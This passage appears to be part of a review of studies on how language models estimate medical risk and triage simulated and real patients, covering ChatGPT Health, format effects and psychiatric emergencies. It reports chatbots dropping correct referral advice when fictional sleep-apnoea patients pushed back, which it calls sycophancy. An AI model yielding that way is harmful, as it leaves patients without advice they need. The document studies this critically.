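Researchers can also ask a model to state the probability of an event as a percentage. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers ran each of five cases from an earlier survey of 553 American clinicians 100 times. In four cases, GPT-4 had to estimate the probability of a disease before a test and then after a positive or negative result. The fifth was a basic statistics problem with no pre-test estimate. The table gives GPT-4's median estimates beside reference values from scientific studies.

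| Case | Reference before test | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Reference after positive test | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart) | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteriuria (bacteria in the urine) | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
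| Statistics problem | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4's estimates before testing were well above the reference values for pneumonia, breast cancer and bacteriuria, and within the reference range for cardiac ischaemia. The breast cancer figure is uncertain because the published median of 1% lies outside the published interquartile range of 2% to 2%. The clinicians' medians were too high in all four cases. GPT-4's average error before testing was smaller than theirs in each case, partly because its answers varied less.

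The errors have different causes. In the bacteriuria case, the question described the patient as having a urinary tract infection, but the patient had only harmless bacteria. Some clinicians noticed the mistake, but GPT-4 apparently accepted the label, so a better base rate for urinary infections would not have helped.

For cardiac ischaemia, GPT-4 estimated a reasonable 3% probability before testing and 69% after a positive test. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, while the reference values imply only 2 to 3, so GPT-4 gave far too much weight to the test result.

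Errors like these would mostly cause false alarms. However, when the correct answer is below 1%, an estimate has much more room to be too high than too low, so overestimates were likely for breast cancer and bacteriuria. The correct answer for pneumonia left room for error in both directions, and GPT-4 still overestimated it. These results show that language models don't always underestimate uncommon diseases, but four conditions and one model from 2023 can't establish a general tendency.

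### Why a next-word probability is not a risk

Researchers can also read a probability directly from a model's prediction of the next token. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others on the records of 660 hospital patients. Doctors had determined from the records that 43% of the patients had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 11% had heart failure. Gao and colleagues turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave the text to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B.

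| Method | Source of the probability | How well it separated patients with and without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probability | The model's probabilities for "A. Yes" and "B. No" when asked whether the patient has the disease | No better than chance (average score 49.9%) |
| Stated probability | The percentage the model writes when asked how likely the disease is | About the same as chance (50.9%) |
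| Classifier on internal numbers | A standard statistical program that learns from the model's internal numbers | Best of the three model-based methods, and almost equal to the baseline for sepsis |
| Baseline | The same kind of program, using the laboratory results directly | Best overall |

Coin flips would score 50%. The next-word probabilities were always between 32.3% and 33.7%, so they carried almost no information about the patient. They were about 10 points too low for sepsis and about 22 points too high for heart failure. Whether the models appeared to underestimate or overestimate disease therefore depended on which condition was studied.

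Even a model that predicts text perfectly could misestimate risk. If doctors write "yes" only when a disease is more likely than not, they will always write "no" for patients with an 11% risk. A model that predicted their notes perfectly would give "yes" a probability of zero for these patients, which is 11 percentage points below their actual risk.

Stated percentages were often even less well calibrated. For heart failure, Llama's percentages differed from the observed frequencies by 77 points on average. Since 11% of the patients had the condition, the model must have greatly overestimated it. When the description also gave the patient's sex, the gap fell to 1 point. A drop this large may be due more to the format of the replies than to any estimate of risk.

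The classifier, a kind of probe, did better because it was trained on patients with known diagnoses. Its success shows that the model retained information from the laboratory results internally, but doesn't show that the model had computed the risk. Both models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### When the question supplies the base rate

GPT-4's correct answer to the statistics problem suggests that a model can combine figures properly even if its own estimates are poor. Other tests of base-rate neglect have given mixed results on how reliably models do this. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study that found GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people, and *BASIL* (2025) cites another in which models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did. According to *CogBias*, both people and models neglect base rates less when a problem gives counts of cases, called natural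 frequencies, instead of percentages.

A puzzle about a lying cat shows why counts help. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, Araya (2025) gave it to models that reason step by step. A hidden card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card is elsewhere. The cat says the card is not next to it. Where is the card?

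If 100 cards are hidden, 90 are next to the cat, and the cat lies by denying that 18 of them are there. The other ten are elsewhere, and the cat truthfully denies that nine of them are next to it. Since 18 of the 27 denials are lies, the card is next to the cat with probability 18/27, or two-thirds, when the cat denies it. Someone who ignored the 90% would compare only the cat's chances of denying it, 20% if the card is next to the cat and 90% if it isn't, and conclude with 82% confidence that the card was elsewhere.

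The models counted cases only when told to, and even then inconsistently. Different models sometimes gave opposite answers. Base-rate neglect may not explain all the wrong answers, because Araya's prompt also required the models to work out from coordinates which book was closest to the cat.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. The models then learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery and revised their estimates. The researchers also asked them what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so they could check each revision against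 Bayes' rule using the model's own figures.

The models' revisions came close to what Bayes' rule requires, as people's had in an earlier study of 294 participants. But in 99% to 100% of the trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people tended to allow for a few. The difference between 0% and 1%, negligible in most calculations, matters here. Suppose a model gives the woman a 27% chance of being the doctor, and 30% of doctors perform surgery (an invented figure). If 1% of nurses do too, learning that she performed surgery raises the probability that she is the doctor to about 92%. If no nurses do, it rises to 100%, and under Bayes' rule, no ordinary evidence can then lower it.

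This is the clearest case in these experiments of models underestimating the probability of something uncommon, but it is a mild one, since few nurses perform surgery and "0%" may be a rounded answer. The order of the questions also affected the estimates. When Vitali and Banaji asked about doctors and nurses in general first, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were exactly 100%, compared with a median of 95% when they asked afterwards.

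Both models also condemned a person for saying that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates themselves. But the models' low marks for the person's accuracy are at least consistent with their own figures, because if no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors.

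### When the model has to supply the base rate

Patients rarely state a base rate, so a chatbot usually has to provide its own. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, give the example of a tired, somewhat overweight, non-smoking woman of 45 who asks how likely she is to have diabetes. They compared models' answers with ten American datasets on subjects such as health, education, work and crime, and found that the models did poorly overall.

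Estimating these probabilities is difficult partly because each added detail multiplies the number of groups. Ten age groups, two sexes, five weight bands and two smoking categories make 200 groups, and few texts give the diabetes rate for any one of them.

Plečko and colleagues questioned the models in two ways, one of which may underestimate what the models know. In that method, they asked questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and compared the share of "yes" answers with survey results. Jang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not reproduce it in its answers. Similarly, a model that knows the survey figure might still answer "no" every time.

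*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking models for a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The 178 questions concerned statistics that were unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' estimates were about as good as estimates from five random observations. On the health questions, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, beat an estimate based on data from five people 74% of the time, but one based on data from 30 people only 38% of the time. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

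Five observations can give a rough idea of an average weight, but they will almost never include a case of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Models may give better estimates than this for well-documented diseases, whose rates appear in textbooks. This limitation is more likely to matter for an unusual group, such as back-pain patients who have just started a particular drug.

Some models' diagnostic answers may reflect frequencies in text more than frequencies among patients. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that chooses a diagnosis according to how often each disease appears alongside the patient's symptoms in a model's training text. Using these counts alone, the program can match a language model on exam-style questions, though the language model may work differently. *Large Language Models for medical applications*, an editorial, describes a study of 75 difficult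 cases in which the success of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depended more on how much the literature discusses a disease than on how many people get it.

### Which way the errors go

There is less evidence on more recent models, and they do not all err in the same direction. *OptimismBench* (2026) included questions about health habits, such as whether a person will keep up an exercise routine. GPT-5.4-mini was biased towards optimism by 19.9 percentage points, and Anthropic's Sonnet towards pessimism by 10.2. The subject of the question explained only 1.4% of the variation in bias, so the bias depended mainly on the model. Language made some difference, as the bias of Google's Gemini Flash was 5.1 points in English and 7.5 in Chinese. These questions concern everyday outcomes, and the size of the bias could be quite different for rare emergencies.

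The wording of an instruction can even change whether a model flags too many errors or too few. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on finding errors in clinical text. On at least one set of texts, seven of them flagged too many errors when the instructions were neutral and too few when the instructions were conservative. Qwen3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese texts and 69% of the Japanese ones. The study measured answers, not probabilities, so the models may have changed their threshold for flagging an error without changing their estimates.

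The general claim that language models underestimate rare events is therefore wrong. Whether they overestimate or underestimate depends on the event, how the question is asked, and the model. The critics' narrower worry about emergencies that patients describe in mild words is unresolved, because none of these experiments changed only how alarming the same emergency sounded.

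## Simulated emergencies put to chatbots

A patient who describes a symptom to a chatbot usually wants to know how soon to see a doctor, a decision called triage. Researchers can test chatbots' triage advice with vignettes whose urgency they have decided beforehand. The best-known test of this kind is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026). They reported that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched on 7 January 2026, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They suggested that its training data might be part of the reason.

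### 960 answers about 30 scenarios

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to a worsening asthma attack, in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, varying the patient's race and sex. Some variants also added an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance, or a remark from someone close to the patient ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). Between 9 and 11 January, the researchers entered all 960 messages on the ChatGPT Health website, which was then running GPT-5-mini in its "thinking" mode.

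Every message told the chatbot to rely only on the information provided, explain its view briefly, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose even when it would normally have asked a question. Three physicians on the research team had used clinical guidelines to judge the correct level for each vignette. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct level.

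| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's abstract says that the most dangerous failures were concentrated at the extremes, and puts "35%" in brackets after non-urgent cases and "48%" after emergencies. These look like failure rates but are accuracies, so the failure rates are 65% and 52%. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, correctly reported that the system identified non-urgent cases 35% of the time. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* gave the right failure rate for non-urgent cases but wrongly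 said that 64.8% of safe patients were told to seek immediate care. Most of the wrong answers in these cases recommended an appointment within weeks, and none sent the patient to the emergency room.

### Two illnesses behind the headline

The 52% is 33 misses in 64 answers to four vignettes about two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 15 of 16 answers when it had only the symptoms and in 13 of 16 when it also had the findings. For ketoacidosis, it made no errors when it had only the symptoms and five when it also had the laboratory results.

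The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four doses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with findings, blood oxygen was slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly high, which the researchers took as a sign of impending respiratory failure. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation. But it also noted in its explanations that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and in most answers it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case, the chatbot named the condition, called it early or mild, and sometimes advised the same delay.

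A model's written explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer, but these explanations make it unlikely that the model missed emergencies because it lacked knowledge. The findings of Yamin and colleagues also support this, since GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies when told that missing them had serious consequences.

If the 64 answers were independent, 33 misses would put the true miss rate between 39% and 64%. But the 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness, and the variations rarely changed the answer. A reviewer quoted in Ramaswamy and colleagues' peer-review file objected that the system was therefore not really tested 960 times.

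That reviewer had also questioned how few emergencies there were, so the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta) and tested ChatGPT Health on them on 27 January. It sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. Of the six emergency scenarios tested in total, it missed one most of the time. With so few scenarios, the true share of emergencies missed could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%, even if the six were a random sample. The sample was not random, because the researchers chose the four added scenarios as classic cases. The product may also have changed between the two rounds of testing.

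Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, issued a press release titled *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. It said that the tool handled textbook emergencies well but under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care. It did not say that there were four such cases.

### How training data entered the explanation

ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale and least accurate at its ends. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to central-tendency bias, a pull towards middling answers, "potentially reflecting underrepresentation of clinical extremes in training data". The training-data explanation is the critics' argument about rare events, but it came from a reviewer rather than from the experiment. The reviewer wrote that the errors "likely reflect expected training-data distributional properties", and the researchers added the idea to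 their discussion as a possibility. Neither the reviewer nor the researchers presented evidence about the training data, which OpenAI has not published.

The study's results fit the explanation poorly. A sore throat is at the non-urgent extreme, but it is hardly underrepresented in text. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to a doctor in 13 of 16 answers. When the message also included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, the chatbot did so in none. Across all the non-urgent vignettes, adding such findings raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. Information missing from the message explains that change better than a lack of training data does.

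At levels B and C, where an answer can be wrong in either direction, 43 of the 46 wrong answers moved away from the middle, the opposite of what a bias towards the middle would produce. Eight told patients who needed an appointment to stay at home, and 35 sent patients to the emergency room when they could have waited a day or two. Most of the 35 concerned Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face that can resemble a stroke. Errors at levels A and D can only move towards the middle, so their direction can't show whether there is a bias.

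The pattern could arise without any shortage of training data, because the scale has ends. Suppose a system thinks a case is 45% likely to be level D, 35% likely to be C and 20% likely to be B. D is the most likely level, but choosing it would be wrong by an average of 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.75 levels, while choosing C would be wrong by an average of 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.65 levels. A system that minimizes its average error would therefore choose C. Since there is no level above D or below A, uncertainty can only lower the answer for an emergency and can only raise it for a level A case.

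However, being at the end of the scale doesn't always lower accuracy. Suppose a system picks the right level 70% of the time and otherwise slips one level up or down with equal probability. If slips off the end of the scale have no effect, it would score 85% at levels A and D and 70% at B and C. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how a system handles uncertainty, so this rival explanation needs its own evidence. It also doesn't explain the errors that moved towards the ends of the scale.

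The four emergency vignettes may have been unusually difficult. With the textbook cases included, ChatGPT Health was right in 159 of 192 answers about emergencies (83%). That is higher than its 77% at level C, so accuracy no longer falls for emergencies.

The scoring rules also affected which cases counted as emergencies. The physicians accepted either C or D for 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut. In these cases, ChatGPT Health chose C, the less urgent option, about 73% of the time, and 99.5% of its answers counted as correct. If the physicians had accepted only D, its accuracy would have been about 27%. If they had also accepted C for the asthma attack, the only remaining misses would have been 5 of 32 answers about ketoacidosis. Over the whole study, 96% of answers were acceptable when two levels were allowed and 66% when only one was.

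A narrower version of the training-data explanation could still be right. Training text about asthma may contain many descriptions of patients who can barely speak and few of patients who are getting worse but can still talk. Researchers could check this by counting these descriptions in the training text of open models, as Jia and colleagues did for abbreviations.

### The same patients in four formats

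According to Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Few patients ask for a single-letter answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format mattered. The team ran two studies on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

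The first study used its own 17 scenarios, which language models had drafted under a physician's direction. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered either under exam-style rules like those in the original test or in free text, as in an ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted the free-text answers into answer letters. Average accuracy was 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% in free text.

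The researchers kept the patient's details fixed, changed only the form of the answer, and ran 25 trials of each combination. In the asthma scenario, the results differed greatly.

| Model | Emergency care, letter required | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
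| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

An early version of the paper concluded that the format, "not model capability", caused the failures. But the asthma scenario differed from the one in the original test, and the broader comparison changed both the instructions to the model and the form of the answer.

The second study used all 60 of Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately. A language model rewrote each vignette in the words a patient might use, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same versions of Claude and Gemini as before.

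| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, free text made the results worse. On the four vignettes behind the original headline, the models appeared to miss half the emergencies when they answered patients in prose, but only about a fifth when the same messages asked them to answer with a letter.

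The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50% figure implies. Every miss was a C, never a B or an A. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

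The judges also disagreed about these cases. When models answered the original wording in free text, one judge found that one of six answers sent the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to the emergency room, while the other judge found that five did. Under-triage on the four vignettes was 46% by the first judge's labels and 25% by the second's. Part of the variation in the table therefore comes from how the judges converted free-text answers into letters.

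But scoring may not explain all of the difference between formats. The models produced new answers for each format, so a model asked to answer with a letter might have decided differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

The six models under-triaged in 16.7% of their answers to the original messages, so the claim that chatbots miss half of all emergencies doesn't hold for them. All eight misses concerned the asthma patient without findings. The results also contradict the claim that the exam format causes the misses and that natural conversation would prevent them, because requiring a letter as the answer produced the failures in the first study but removed most of them in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their data do not support the early version's claim as a general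 one.

ChatGPT Health still did worse than the six models on the asthma case. When given the patient's findings and the original instructions, the six models recommended emergency care in all 12 of their answers, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The comparison is imperfect because the six models saw only the basic version of each vignette, with no added remark or obstacle to care.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their figures with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic variants, in which it missed one of four emergencies. This comparison makes the product look better than it was, and a single variant is too little to judge by. For the asthma patient without findings, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in only one of 16 variants, which happened to be the basic one.

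Doctors may also disagree about the correct answer. The physician who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room at once. The physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range for only six of the 15 most contested answers in that sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, write that no experienced clinician would delay care for either patient. One reviewer's opinion isn't enough to show which label is correct, but any report of a miss rate that depends on a disputed label should mention the dispute.

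A single message also leaves out most of a consultation. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet reported, and 37% asked a direct question. A real patient could reply with a glucose reading, and the chatbot could change its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this with replies written in advance, so that every model receives the same information if it asks.

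Using patients' wording made little difference when the models had to answer with a letter, with 10 misses out of 48 in the patient's style and 8 in the original. This is some evidence that models don't rely on clinical language to recognize danger. The comparison did not test emergencies described in mild words, because the physician removed rewrites that made a case sound less urgent.

A newer set of models also differed widely on questions about breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Over-triage across all 150 cases ranged from 5% to 7%, so the models that missed more high-risk cases did not produce substantially fewer false alarms.

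### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger test produced nearly the opposite pattern. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the models were right about 94.4% of emergencies, 52.4% of cases that needed attention within 24 to 48 hours, 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, and 46.2% of routine cases.

GPT-5.4 wrote the 112 vignettes, one at each of four levels of urgency for 28 combinations of illness and risk, and a psychiatrist reviewed them. For each trial, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a vignette into a long message from the patient or someone close to them. The message contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. The 15 models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4; GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash; Grok-4 and Grok-3; DeepSeek-V3.2; Llama 4 Maverick;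 Mistral Large 2512; and Qwen3-235B.

The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases independently. The models under-triaged 8.1% of the vignettes that at least three-quarters of the raters considered emergencies.

The models' stated confidence was high in all 23 misses, but it was also high in 95.6% of all answers, so it did little to distinguish good advice from bad. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was no more useful. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

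The reasons given for the misses resemble those in the asthma case. The models often noted that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, then justified a delay on the grounds that a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence, was missing. This suggests that models may rely too heavily on the best-known signs of an emergency. A fair test would add or remove one such sign without changing the danger.

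Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the vignette called for. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. The models ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways and differed mainly in their thresholds between urgency levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted these thresholds for each model using one set of messages, then applied them to new messages about the same vignettes. Accuracy improved without more missed emergencies, though the adjustment might work less well on new patients.

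These 15 models did best on emergencies, which is evidence against the idea that training on text generally makes models worse at the extremes. The comparison does not rule out a training-data problem for particular conditions, because the two tests used different illnesses and an emergency written by a model may be more obvious than a real one.

The answer format mattered much less here than in the asthma case. When the instructions left out the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the models recognized 96.2% of emergencies. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level for the same vignette only 63% of the time. They agreed least on the middle levels, so some of the models' apparent errors there may be reasonable disagreements.

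Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies in the original ChatGPT Health vignettes. All its misses occurred when the message gave only symptoms. ChatGPT Health had missed slightly more emergencies when the message also gave findings than when it gave only symptoms, so the effect of extra information apparently depends on the product.

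### Crisis messages that came and went

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American suicide and crisis line, whatever level of urgency it assigns. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with 14 vignettes, which presented seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings. The banner appeared at least once for only 4 of the 14.

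In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought of a specific method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only the symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk. Adding medical data did not always suppress the banner. In another scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers with findings and in only 7 without them.

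Mount Sinai described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". There is strong evidence that they were inconsistent, but only weak evidence that they were inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, only one of the three scenarios ever triggered the banner. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its supplementary table about whether one of the patients had a method in mind.

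These failures differ in kind from the asthma case. The researchers describe the banner as a feature of the platform, so it can fail even if the model's advice is sound. For the 27-year-old, every answer recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as safe. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the missing banner.

### Reassuring friends and reluctant patients

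A remark from a friend or relative changed some of ChatGPT Health's recommendations. In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the answer differed from the usual one in 32 of 240 cases with a remark and 8 of 240 without, a fourfold difference. The published odds ratio of 11.7 is larger because it compares answers within each vignette. Some remarks raised a false alarm, according to the methods, although the abstract describes them as playing down symptoms. Of the 40 answers that differed, 21 were less urgent than usual and 19 were more urgent. Nearly all the changes that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

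In the vignettes with one correct level, the remarks made no significant difference. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 urgent and emergency cases with a remark and 20 of 112 without one. Friends' reassurance therefore does not explain the missed asthma attacks. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between Black and white patients.

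Such remarks may sway other models more easily. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the original ketoacidosis message without laboratory results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight with one. For asthma, it did so in five of the eight variants without a remark and two of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 variants of the two cases. The six-model comparison left out the remarks, so it could have underestimated how often Claude Opus 4.6 would miss these emergencies.

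Patients can put more pressure on a chatbot than this by arguing with its advice. Ratneswaran and colleagues, a British team, tested the effect with obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They presented the results at the European Respiratory Society's congress in September 2026, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that they created seven fictional patients, all of whom needed a medical assessment, and held 700 conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Neither account gives the model versions.

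Each patient appeared in two versions with the same medical details, one who accepted the advice to see a doctor and one who played down the symptoms and refused tests. The chatbots maintained the correct recommendation in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients and in 225 of 350 (64%) with reluctant patients.

The chatbots dropped their recommendation most often in some of the most dangerous cases. When patients were reluctant, the chatbots kept the recommendation in 22% of conversations with a patient whose symptoms suggested severe apnoea, and in 32% with one who had already fallen asleep at the wheel. Some answers to the second patient didn't mention the risk of driving. Assuming 50 such conversations per patient, the chatbots kept the recommendation in 27 of 100 conversations with these two patients and in 198 of 250 (79%) with the other five. Depending on the chatbot, between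 about a quarter and a half of the conversations with reluctant patients ended with lifestyle advice instead of a referral.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. A good doctor would respect a patient's right to refuse a test while repeating why the test matters. But reluctance is not evidence of good health. By Bayes' rule, it should lower the estimated risk only if people without apnoea are more likely to be reluctant than people with it. The recommendation should have stayed the same because the patients' medical details had not changed.

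The study used only seven invented patients, so it cannot show how often chatbots yield to patients in practice, and it did not measure harm. But the same chatbots gave the right advice to every cooperative patient, which is unusually clear evidence that the failures came from yielding rather than from missing information. Sleep apnoea is also not rare, although doctors fail to diagnose an estimated 80% to 90% of moderate and severe cases. More training text about the condition would therefore do little for the patient who fell asleep at the wheel, because the chatbots could already produce the right recommendation but dropped it when the patient objected.

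## Studies of real patients and systems in use

All of these tests used invented patients, and real patients describe their symptoms less neatly. Some researchers run models on old hospital records, which doesn't affect anyone's care. Others follow patients who used a system themselves or whose clinicians used one.

### Greek emergency patients

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the records of 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. On arrival, a physician had given each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (not urgent). The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and had to choose a level, a clinic and whether to admit the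 patient.

The main measure was weighted kappa, which compares the model's levels with the physicians':

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$D$ is the average squared difference between the two levels, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if someone shuffled the model's answers among the patients. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. DeepSeek scored 0.467, Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402 and GPT-5 Instant came last with 0.176. (The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same score as DeepSeek, which conflicts with the detailed results.)

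The paper does not report sensitivity for level 1, and kappa can be high even when that sensitivity is zero. Suppose physicians place 10 of 1,000 patients at level 1 (immediate danger), 190 at level 2, 500 at level 3, 250 at level 4 and 50 at level 5. A model matches the physicians except that it puts all ten level 1 patients at level 2. Its squared differences add up to 10, compared with about 1,288 expected if its ratings were shuffled randomly among the patients, so $\kappa_w = 1 - 10/1288 = 0.99$, which is almost perfect agreement.

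Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing a clinic, had an F1 score of 0.185 for the "Shock Room", where the hospital sends its most critical patients. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so at least one of the two was 18.5% or lower. Nedos and colleagues say that sensitivity was low and that the model sent many of these patients to internal medicine. They suggest that missing data on vital signs made severe cases harder to recognize.

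Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admission for about 75% of the patients whom physicians admitted. GPT-5 Instant did so for fewer than 25%, even though it rated urgency slightly too high on average. Urgency and admission are different decisions, but this shows that a model can be cautious on one measure and still miss most of the serious cases on another.

All these figures treat the physicians' labels as correct. The physicians could see the patient, while the models had only what someone had written down, so some disagreements reflect missing information. Physicians also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most when a category is rare. Suppose ten patients truly belong at level 1, and the physicians put eight of them there, along with four who don't belong. A perfect model would find all ten but agree with only eight of the physicians' twelve level 1 labels, so its measured sensitivity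 would be 67%. The two patients only the model recognized would count as over-triage. Nobody followed the patients up, so the study can't show who was right.

### Opposite errors in American and Korean records

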